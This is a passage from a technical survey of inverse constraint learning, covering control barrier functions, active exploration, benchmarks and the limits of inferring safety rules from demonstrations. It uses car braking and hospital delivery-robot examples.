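If the demonstrations come from the middle car, the constraint is too strict for the car with the best brakes. At 20 m/s, it keeps that car at least 40 metres from the wall, although 20 would be enough. If the car starts 30 metres away at that speed, every policy violates the constraint immediately, even though the car could stop safely.

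The same constraint is dangerous for the car with the weakest brakes if the planner checks only the current state. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, the car satisfies the constraint but can no longer stop in time. A planner that simulates the whole run with the car's own dynamics avoids this problem, because it rejects any plan that would enter the forbidden states later.

Qadri and colleagues argue that such a planner would be too cautious unless the constraint came from a car so agile that its tube was no larger than the failure set. This is hard to reconcile with their assumption that the tubes are nested, with the more agile car's tube inside the less agile car's. From any state outside its own tube, the less agile car can stay outside that tube forever. It then also stays outside the smaller tube it received as a constraint, so the constraint rules out nothing that was safe. In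 the example, the less agile car's minimum distance at 20 m/s is 80 metres whether it plans with the wall or with the middle car's tube.

They suggest, but did not test, two ways to make constraints easier to transfer. One is to learn constraints on features that do not depend on the dynamics. The other is to collect demonstrations from systems with different dynamics, learn a constraint from each, and keep only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the three cars, the second method would give the tube of the car with the best brakes, which is closer to the wall than the other cars' tubes but still not identical to it.

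### Control barrier functions

For an engineer who wants to keep the same car safe, the tube is more useful than the failure set. One tool for this is a control barrier function $B$, which is zero or more in a safe set of states and negative outside it. In every state $x$, some control $u$ must satisfy

$$\dot B(x,u) + \alpha(B(x)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition limits how fast $B$ may fall. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system never leaves the safe set. A safety filter uses the condition to correct another controller by choosing the permitted control closest to the one that controller proposed.

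For the car that can brake at 5 m/s², a suitable barrier function is $B = d - v^2/10$, the distance left over after an emergency stop, with $\alpha(B) = B$. At 20 m/s and 60 metres from the wall, the filter lets the car keep its speed but not accelerate. At 50 metres the car must slow down by at least 2.5 m/s², and at 40 metres it must brake fully. The distance to the wall alone would not work as a barrier function, because at 10 metres and 20 m/s the distance would be shrinking too fast and braking would not immediately change that.

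Training a barrier function requires examples of safe and unsafe states, including unsafe states from which failure is inevitable. The 2025 paper *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses an inferred constraint to label these examples. Its method requires the dynamics, expert demonstrations, and a reference controller that pursues the task without regard for safety. It compares the expert's states with those the reference controller reaches under the current constraint, and updates the constraint to separate the two. It then uses the constraint to label new simulated runs and trains a neural barrier function on them.

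The table compares the result with a barrier function trained on the true labels.

| Task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, inferred labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that can move in any direction | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car with fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Drone | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

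In the drone task, the drone collided in at least 65% of runs when it used either of two earlier methods for learning barrier functions from demonstrations. The 17.1% collision rate is therefore a large improvement, though still far too high for a real drone. Some of the collisions were due to a shortcut used to speed up training, and without it the rate fell to 9.3%.

The results are also sensitive to the constraint's threshold for classifying a state as unsafe, which the researchers chose separately for most tasks. The barrier function is a trained network, so it is not guaranteed to satisfy the inequality everywhere.

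### Exploring where the constraint is uncertain

A learner that can act in the environment can choose which information to collect. Yue and colleagues consider an agent that does not know the transition probabilities and must visit a state to learn about it. In each state it visits, it observes what the expert would do and where its own action leads. Their theory assumes finitely many states and actions, and either a hard constraint or a soft one with an expert who never chooses randomly.

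Their first algorithm, BEAR, calculates how wrong the inferred cost of each state-action pair could still be. This bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits. BEAR then treats the bound as a reward, so that the agent heads for the places where the cost is most uncertain. With high probability, it reaches an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ after a number of samples of at most about

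$$\frac{\sigma^2\, |S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^2\, \varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor $\sigma$ itself grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by about a million if nothing else changes. As in the comparison between correction terms and cost functions, $\sigma$ is also larger when some action is only slightly better or worse than the expert's choice.

BEAR spends time on places that no sensible policy would visit. The second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that could still turn out to be optimal, meaning that their estimated reward is close to the best and their estimated cost is not far over the budget. Its bound is the smaller of BEAR's bound and

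$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(6\varepsilon' + \xi)^2\, |S||A|}{A_{\min}^2\, \varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the error after the previous round, $\xi$ is the budget and $A_{\min}$ is the smallest difference in expected cost between an action and the optimal policy. Constraints are easier to infer when this difference is large and the budget is tight.

On the four grids, Yue and colleagues compared the two algorithms with four standard exploration strategies, including random exploration. All six reached similar performance, but PCSE needed the fewest samples. It also found plausible constraints in a continuous maze, a setting the theory does not cover.

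Neither algorithm can reveal a ban on the gravel path to the ward, because the expert has no reason to take that path and more data about it doesn't change the expert's choice. PCSE also steers the agent towards high rewards because constraints are likely there, which could take a real robot into the mud.

### Asking for the right demonstration

The learner can also ask the expert for particular demonstrations. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, let the learner choose the start and goal of each new demonstration. They give it the dynamics and the demonstrator's cost, which is lower for short, smooth paths. They also assume that each demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change to the path would improve it.

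The method uses the KKT conditions to find the points where a demonstration touches the unknown constraint, and the direction in which the constraint lies at each point. It then fits a Gaussian process to these points. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, so it provides many possible constraint boundaries and a measure of uncertainty at every point.

The learner then draws several possible boundaries from this distribution and finds the most uncertain point on each. It asks for runs that start and end on opposite sides of that point, so that the shortest permitted path should touch the real boundary nearby. If the boundary is further away than expected, the expert's path will show that too. In the hospital, the learner would similarly ask for a delivery to the kiosk, because the obvious shortcut there crosses gravel.

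Qiu and colleagues compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table gives the proportion of sampled points that each approach correctly classified as safe or unsafe.

| System | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 100% | 99.12% |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 99.56% | 94.92% |
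| Drone | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the drone, this means about one-seventh as many errors. Random sampling already classified most points correctly, but its errors were concentrated near the edges of the obstacles, where accuracy matters most for a robot that has to pass close by. The method also did better with a real seven-jointed arm, but Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figures because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

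This approach requires an expert who can demonstrate the task on request from any starting point. A simulated expert can do this easily, but a hospital would have to interrupt its deliveries to provide these demonstrations.

### Imagining better runs

Zhang and colleagues use a fixed set of safe demonstrations and let the learner explore only in a model. Their method, CF-KKT, assumes that the reward is known and differentiable, but it learns the dynamics from the demonstrations. It starts at a state from a demonstration and slightly changes the next few actions to generate better-scoring runs, which it treats as evidence of a constraint.

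A short run can score well but leave the agent worse off later. A car that doesn't brake, for example, gets further in the next two seconds but may then be unable to stop. The method therefore adds an estimate of the reward the agent could still earn afterwards. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstration is the best permitted run, and the dynamics and these later rewards are known exactly, any altered run that scores higher must violate the constraint within the altered steps.

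In this ideal case, a run that ends in a state from which a crash is inevitable scores minus infinity, so it does not count as evidence. Only real violations count, so entering the tube is not enough. The training procedure separates the two less clearly because it raises the average cost over all the altered steps, including those before the violation.

The first test of CF-KKT used four two-dimensional mazes. Each score was the area shared by the true and inferred unsafe regions, divided by the total area the two regions covered. CF-KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the leading earlier method that learns from fixed data. For every method, the 15% of points with the highest costs were marked as unsafe, which made the task somewhat easier because no method had to infer the size of the unsafe region.

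On five simulated robots, policies based on the constraints that CF-KKT learned had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than policies from the same earlier method. The largest improvement was on a four-legged robot, which violated the constraint in about 3 of 1,000 time steps instead of 88, but earned 10% less reward. CF-KKT inferred its constraints from 50,000 recorded expert steps, while the earlier method used those steps and 200,000 more from policies that could break the constraint.

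When the researchers specified the form of the constraint and left only one threshold unknown, a related method could estimate that threshold from a single expert run. With a true threshold of −3, it estimated −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another, whose demonstrations were further from satisfying the optimality conditions.

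## Safety requirements that remain hard to capture

In most tests of constraint inference, the learner has to find a limit on a single variable. Real safety rules often have exceptions, differ between people or depend on facts that nobody recorded.

### A benchmark of simple limits

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put together a common set of tests because earlier researchers had mostly designed their own. The tests use five simulated robots and a highway based on recordings of German traffic, divided into 3,041 scenes. In each scene, the learner controls one car and the other vehicles follow their recorded paths.

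Nobody knows which constraints the recorded drivers obeyed, so Liu and colleagues chose the constraints themselves. They then trained agents with access to these constraints and kept only the runs without violations as demonstrations.

They compared four methods. The imitation baseline adapts generative adversarial imitation learning and lowers the reward for behaviour unlike the expert's. The classifier method trains a network to separate the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's and uses the result as a constraint. The maximum entropy method comes from Anwar and colleagues. The variational method, which is new, infers a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint.

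Like the method of Subramanian and colleagues, the variational method uses a beta distribution, but over $\phi$, the degree to which a single action is permissible, instead of a score for a whole run. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim q}\left[\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid \phi)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(\phi) \,\|\, p(\phi)\right),$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution and $p$ is a prior chosen in advance. The first term favours constraints that make the demonstrations probable, and the second keeps the distribution close to the prior. The policy has to satisfy constraints sampled from $q$, which makes it more cautious where the learner is uncertain.

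The table gives the share of test runs that broke the true constraint, followed in brackets by the average reward earned before any violation.

| Task | True constraint | Imitation baseline | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | $x \ge -3$ | 0% (3,480) | 47% (870) | 40% (3,020) | 0% (3,810) |
| Ant | $x \ge -3$ | 0% (7,210) | 0% (12,000) | 0% (8,550) | 2% (13,700) |
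| Pendulum | $x \ge -0.015$ | 100% (0.85) | 58% (5.73) | 73% (1.02) | 39% (6.64) |
| Walker | $x \ge -3$ | 0% (28) | 0% (49) | 19% (127) | 7% (93) |
| Swimmer | $x \le 0.5$ | 42% (578) | 84% (142) | 88% (64) | 59% (191) |
| Highway, speed | at most 40 m/s | 14% (−19) | 33% (−0.3) | 31% (1.0) | 24% (−0.9) |
| Highway, distance | at least 20 m | 19% (−17) | 33% (3.8) | 41% (2.2) | 31% (4.6) |

The variational method earned the highest reward on four of the seven tasks. The imitation baseline had the fewest violations on the highway, but it left the road much more often than the other methods. On the highway tasks, the other three methods' rewards had standard deviations between 10 and 12, so the differences between their averages mean little.

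Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the robots' movements. The methods generally tolerated noise with a standard deviation of up to about 0.1. Moderate noise even reduced violations for the classifier and maximum entropy methods, because it led them to infer stricter constraints. When the highway task combined the speed and distance limits, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell significantly.

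### What success on the benchmark shows

Finding the right variable is an achievement, because the learners were not told which one mattered and each observation contained between 4 and 113 numbers. But every true constraint is a fixed limit on one variable, so the benchmark does not test exceptions, memory or rules that combine several conditions. Liu and colleagues also chose limits that an unconstrained agent would tend to break. A rule that hardly affects the expert's route, like the ban on the gravel path, would be much harder to find.

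A learner can have a low violation rate and still infer the wrong constraint. Liu and colleagues compared inferred constraints with the true ones, cell by cell, on four 7-by-7 grids. Most methods reproduced the expert's behaviour well but inferred constraints that differed significantly from the true ones and usually forbade too much.

The 20-metre limit on the highway was a compromise. At the recorded average speed of about 30 m/s, the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front would require a gap of 60 metres, while 20 metres gives only two-thirds of a second. Liu and colleagues tried limits of 40 and 60 metres, but even an agent given the rule drove badly, often leaving the road to keep its distance. They rejected speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s because in many scenes the car was already going faster at the start.

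Subramanian et al. and Hugessen et al. later tested their methods on similar limits. Zhang et al. also had a simulated quadcopter and a swimming robot learn to avoid collisions. This requires finding a region instead of a single limit, but it is still a rule about where the robot may be.

### Demonstrators who break the rule

Many methods assume that every demonstration obeys the constraint. To test what happens when some do not, Liu and colleagues made the expert act randomly at times, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its runs contained a violation. The learners' violation rates rose significantly as this share grew, especially for the imitation baseline and the classifier. The maximum entropy method was the most robust, but it also did much worse at 80%.

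It helps if someone tells the learner which runs were bad. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort the runs into groups, from best to worst. For the delivery robot, a nurse could put clean runs in one group, runs that left mud in the corridor in a second, and runs that left mud in the ward in a third. With 60 runs in each group, the learner gets 10,800 pairwise comparisons without the nurse having to compare any two runs directly.

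The learner knows the reward for the task and looks for penalties that explain the ranking. Each feature has a penalty and a yes-or-no variable for whether it is a constraint at all. If $\bar r(\tau)$ is a run's average reward per step after penalties, the probability that the person prefers run $\tau_i$ to run $\tau_j$ is

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{\beta \bar r(\tau_i) - m}}{e^{\beta \bar r(\tau_i) - m} + e^{\beta \bar r(\tau_j)}}.$$

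The margin $m$ represents how much worse one group is than another. With $\beta = 1$ and no margin, a run whose average is 2 higher has an 88% probability of winning. With a margin of 2, it needs a lead of 4 to reach the same probability, so the learner infers a larger penalty. The person gives only a rough comparison, for example that the gap between bad and very bad runs is four times the gap between good and bad ones. The method then tries several sets of margins and keeps the one that best reproduces that comparison.

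The method finds the penalties by repeatedly changing one penalty or one yes-or-no variable at random. It keeps every change that makes the ranking more probable and some that make it less probable. It does not need to train a new policy after each change, which saves a lot of time.

Papadimitriou and Brown tested the method on a simulated task with two forbidden regions, which had penalties of 10 and 100. Without margins, the method identified both regions and estimated penalties close to the true values. Adding margins improved the estimates significantly. A version without the yes-or-no variables penalized features unrelated to the constraints.

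They then had two simulated robots run towards a line they were not supposed to cross, and compared the method with that of Gaurav and colleagues.

| Robot | True position of the line | Typical error, ranked runs | Typical error, Gaurav and colleagues | Time, ranked runs | Time, Gaurav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 8 | 0.3 | 8.4 | 55 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| Ant | 10 | 0.4 | 10.2 | 53 minutes | 6.3 hours |

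(The errors are square roots of the mean squared errors in the paper.) The older method tended to place the line near the robots' starting positions. However, the comparison was uneven. The new method received 100 runs labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while the older method received 200 runs as examples of good behaviour, even though some crossed the line.

The person who sorts the runs must also be able to recognise a violation. If nobody notices the mud in the ward, that run will be sorted with the acceptable ones. The method also infers penalties rather than bans, so a large enough reward could outweigh them on a new task.

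### Demonstrators with different rules

Suppose the hospital also has a gardening robot that is allowed on mud. If its runs are mixed with the delivery robot's, a ban on mud won't fit all the runs, so a learner that looks for a single constraint may conclude that both robots are allowed on mud.

*Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, by Qiao, Liu and colleagues, infers a separate constraint for each type of demonstrator. The runs are not labelled by type, so the method has to sort them itself. It estimates how often each type performs each action in each state, then assigns every run to the type under which the whole run is most probable. Whole runs matter because both robots may behave identically in the corridor and differ only outside. The method then infers a constraint and trains a policy for each type, and repeats the process. An extra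 term in the policies' objective keeps the types' behaviour distinct.

Qiao and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, each with two types with opposite position limits. The table gives the violation rates for each type.

| Robot | Single constraint (maximum entropy) | Separate constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% and 50% | 0% and 0% |
| Ant | 0% and 67% | 0% and 0% |
| Swimmer | 79% and 100% | 55% and 28% |
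| Walker | 100% and 100% | 31% and 25% |

The method also recovered when the researchers assigned 20% of the demonstrations to random types in the first round. In a preliminary highway test, one type of car had to keep a distance of 20 metres and the other 40. The policy for the first type always kept more than 20 metres, and the policy for the second mostly kept more than 40.

The experiments assume that no demonstrator breaks its own rule. If the delivery robot sometimes took a forbidden shortcut through the mud, the method could attribute those runs to the gardening robot and treat them as evidence that the shortcut is allowed.

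### Demonstrators with different aims

People can also follow the same rules while wanting different things. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer one set of forbidden states for everyone and separate preferences for each group. The method does not require a known reward. It repeatedly estimates how likely each demonstration is to belong to each group, updates the groups' preferences, and adds the forbidden states that most increase the probability of all the demonstrations.

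In the experiments, one expert preferred to walk on grass and the other on rocks, but neither could enter water. The learner received ten unlabelled runs from each. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of its constraints was 0.027, or less than one wrong cell on average. Two earlier methods, by McPherson and colleagues and by Anwar and colleagues, had errors of 0.25 and 0.36.

Separate preferences explain little of this improvement. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment 50 times with one group and with two. The average error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two, a difference far smaller than the variation between repetitions. The improvement may come from learning the reward instead of assuming it, but the experiments do not test this.

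The learner also forbade some harmless cells that neither expert had visited. It inferred that both experts disliked water, so their detours could reflect a shared preference as well as a ban. Adding groups with different preferences would make a shared dislike less likely but would not rule it out.

The designer has to choose the number of groups in advance. With too few, the method blends different aims into one distorted preference, and with too many, it splits one aim into several. Shah and colleagues suggest cancer treatment as a future application, because patients share limits on toxicity but some want to live as long as possible and others care more about their quality of life.

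### Rules that change during a task

A rule may apply only to part of a task. A robot that passes a clamp along a pipe can move freely until it reaches the opening, but must then keep the clamp aligned with the pipe. Requiring alignment throughout would restrict the approach unnecessarily, while a constraint loose enough for the approach would not keep the clamp aligned inside the pipe.

Park, Noseworthy and colleagues, in *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a single demonstration into subtasks, each with its own goal and constraints. A constraint keeps a feature close to its average during that subtask:

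$$|f_i - \hat f_i| \le \zeta,$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the average and the researchers choose the tolerance $\zeta$.

The method does not fix the number of subtasks in advance. Under its prior, each step of the demonstration joins an existing subtask with probability proportional to the number of steps already in it, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a parameter $\eta$. If 20 other steps have been assigned to subtasks and $\eta = 1$, the prior chance of a new subtask is 1 in 21. The method then alternates between reassigning steps and re-estimating goals and constraints.

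Park and colleagues trained the method on one demonstration with a straight pipe and tested it from 100 random starting positions on each of four pipes.

| Method | Straight pipe | 90° bend | 180° bend | Several bends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward designed by hand | 100 | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| Maximum entropy reward | 99 | 100 | 39 | 0 |
| Subtasks without constraints | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtasks with constraints | 100 | 100 | 97–98 | 95–98 |

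The ranges cover two settings of $\eta$, which produced two and eight subgoals. A real robot arm also passed a clamp along a pipe with several bends and inserted a screwdriver into a hole, though the paper reports no success rates for these tasks.

These results depend heavily on hand-chosen features, including the clamp's distance from the centre of the pipe and its angle relative to the pipe, which both still apply when the pipe bends. With only one demonstration, a feature that stayed constant by chance could also be mistaken for a constraint.

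The method suits tasks that always go through the same stages. If the delivery robot learned mud, mat and ward as three subgoals, it would visit the mat on every run. It would not learn that it needs the mat only after crossing mud.

### Facts missing from the recordings

Suppose the shortest route to the ward goes through a patient's room, and the robot may use it only if the patient agrees. Patients agree on 60% of runs, but the recordings contain only the robot's position. The learner cannot distinguish a run with consent from one without it, because it cannot distinguish any two situations that have identical feature values.

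A forbidden set that fits the demonstrations cannot include the room, so the robot would go through it on every run, including the 40% when the patient objects. A learner that inferred a budget would allow an average of 0.6 entries per run. A robot that entered at random on 60% of runs would stay within this budget but would enter without consent on 24% of all runs.

Intent is even harder to record than consent. Someone who asks the robot to fetch a strong painkiller may want to treat a patient or misuse the drug. The request and the robot's route could be the same in both cases. A hospital can record whether there is a prescription, but that is only indirect evidence of intent.

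The 2024 survey on inverse constrained reinforcement learning by Liu and colleagues describes growing research on learning from human interventions, a method that also works for systems people cannot operate themselves. For example, a patient could stop the robot at the door, which would give the learner an example of unacceptable behaviour. But if the recordings still left out the patient's answer, they would show only that people sometimes stop the robot at this door and sometimes do not.

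### Three requirements compared

The table compares three common safety requirements with the forms of constraint.

| Form | Keep a safe distance for the conditions | Do not enter without permission | Do nothing that cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden set | Possible if the state records distance, speed, weather and traffic | Possible if the state records whether there is a valid permission | Possible in one known environment, after calculating which actions are irreversible |
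| Feature constraint | Possible with a region over several features, or with one feature that combines them | Possible with a feature for "inside without permission" | Possible with a feature for "cannot be undone", calculated again for each environment |
| Cumulative constraint | Possible with a budget of zero and the same information; a larger budget tolerates some unsafe gaps | Possible with a budget of zero and the same information; a larger budget tolerates some unauthorised entries | Possible with a budget of zero and the same information; a larger budget tolerates some irreversible actions |
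| Temporal logic formula | Possible with a proposition for "too close for the conditions" | Possible from a record of requests, answers and entries | Not possible from the events of a run alone |
| Trajectory constraint | Possible if the trajectory records the conditions | Possible from the same record of events | Not possible with one fixed cost for all environments |

Inferring a safe distance for the conditions mainly requires the right features. Suppose rain halves a car's braking power, increasing its stopping distance from 20 m/s from 40 metres to 80, and careful drivers keep at least these distances from obstacles. If the demonstrations don't record the weather, the strictest minimum distance that fits all of them at that speed is 40 metres, half of what the car needs in the rain.

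A designer could instead supply a feature equal to the distance divided by the stopping distance. A single limit of 1 would then cover every speed and type of weather. But calculating the feature requires a formula for the stopping distance, which is most of the rule the learner was supposed to find.

Without such a feature, the learner needs demonstrations in many different conditions. Five ranges of speed, three types of weather and three levels of traffic already make 45 combinations. Driving closer must also have some benefit in each combination, or the learner can infer little about the limit from the drivers' distances. Assuming that the safe distance changes smoothly with speed would reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Memory matters only if the sensors miss something relevant, such as a road that is still wet after the rain has stopped.

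A rule that a robot may not enter a room without the patient's permission needs a record of who gave permission, for which room and for how long. It also needs memory, because the patient may agree several minutes before the robot arrives. An automaton could start in "no permission", move to "permitted" when the patient agrees and to "inside" when the robot enters, and return to "no permission" when it leaves. Entering from "no permission" would break the rule. If the patient can withdraw permission while the robot is inside, the rule must also give the robot time to leave.

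With these records, a few demonstrations can be enough. Suppose the route through the room has length 4 and the detour has length 6. Under the maximum entropy model with $\beta = 1$, a robot that was free to use the room would take the detour only 12% of the time. It would take three detours in a row after a refusal with a probability of about 0.2%, so seeing them would be strong evidence of a rule. Runs in which everyone agreed would provide no such evidence.

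The record must also show who can give permission. If a visitor calls "come in" and the learner counts this as permission, the robot may enter a patient's room without the patient's consent.

A rule against irreversible actions depends on what the robot could do afterwards, like the rule that it must always be able to return to its dock. The dock rule concerns only the robot's position, but undoing an action means restoring everything that matters, so the designer has to decide what that includes.

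If the state contains only the robot's position, knocking over a vase counts as reversible, because the robot can drive back to where it was. If the state also contains the time and the battery's total wear, no action is reversible. The state must therefore include the vase but leave out changes that nobody minds. The designer also has to decide whether an action counts as reversible if the robot needs help to undo it, for example from a porter who can unlock a door.

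For a given choice of features, the learner could use a model of the environment to check whether each action's effects can be undone. A model that omits the possibility of a vase breaking would wrongly treat knocking it over as reversible. Demonstrations of careful behaviour are unlikely to expose this error because they rarely show a vase falling, and a real robot should not knock one over to find out.

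Some irreversible actions are also part of the robot's job. Once a nurse has given a patient the medicine the robot delivered, nobody can take it back. A strict ban on irreversible actions would stop these deliveries, and a learner that required every demonstration to obey the ban would reject it after seeing a single delivery. The hospital would have to record which irreversible actions it had authorised, so this rule also needs information about permission.
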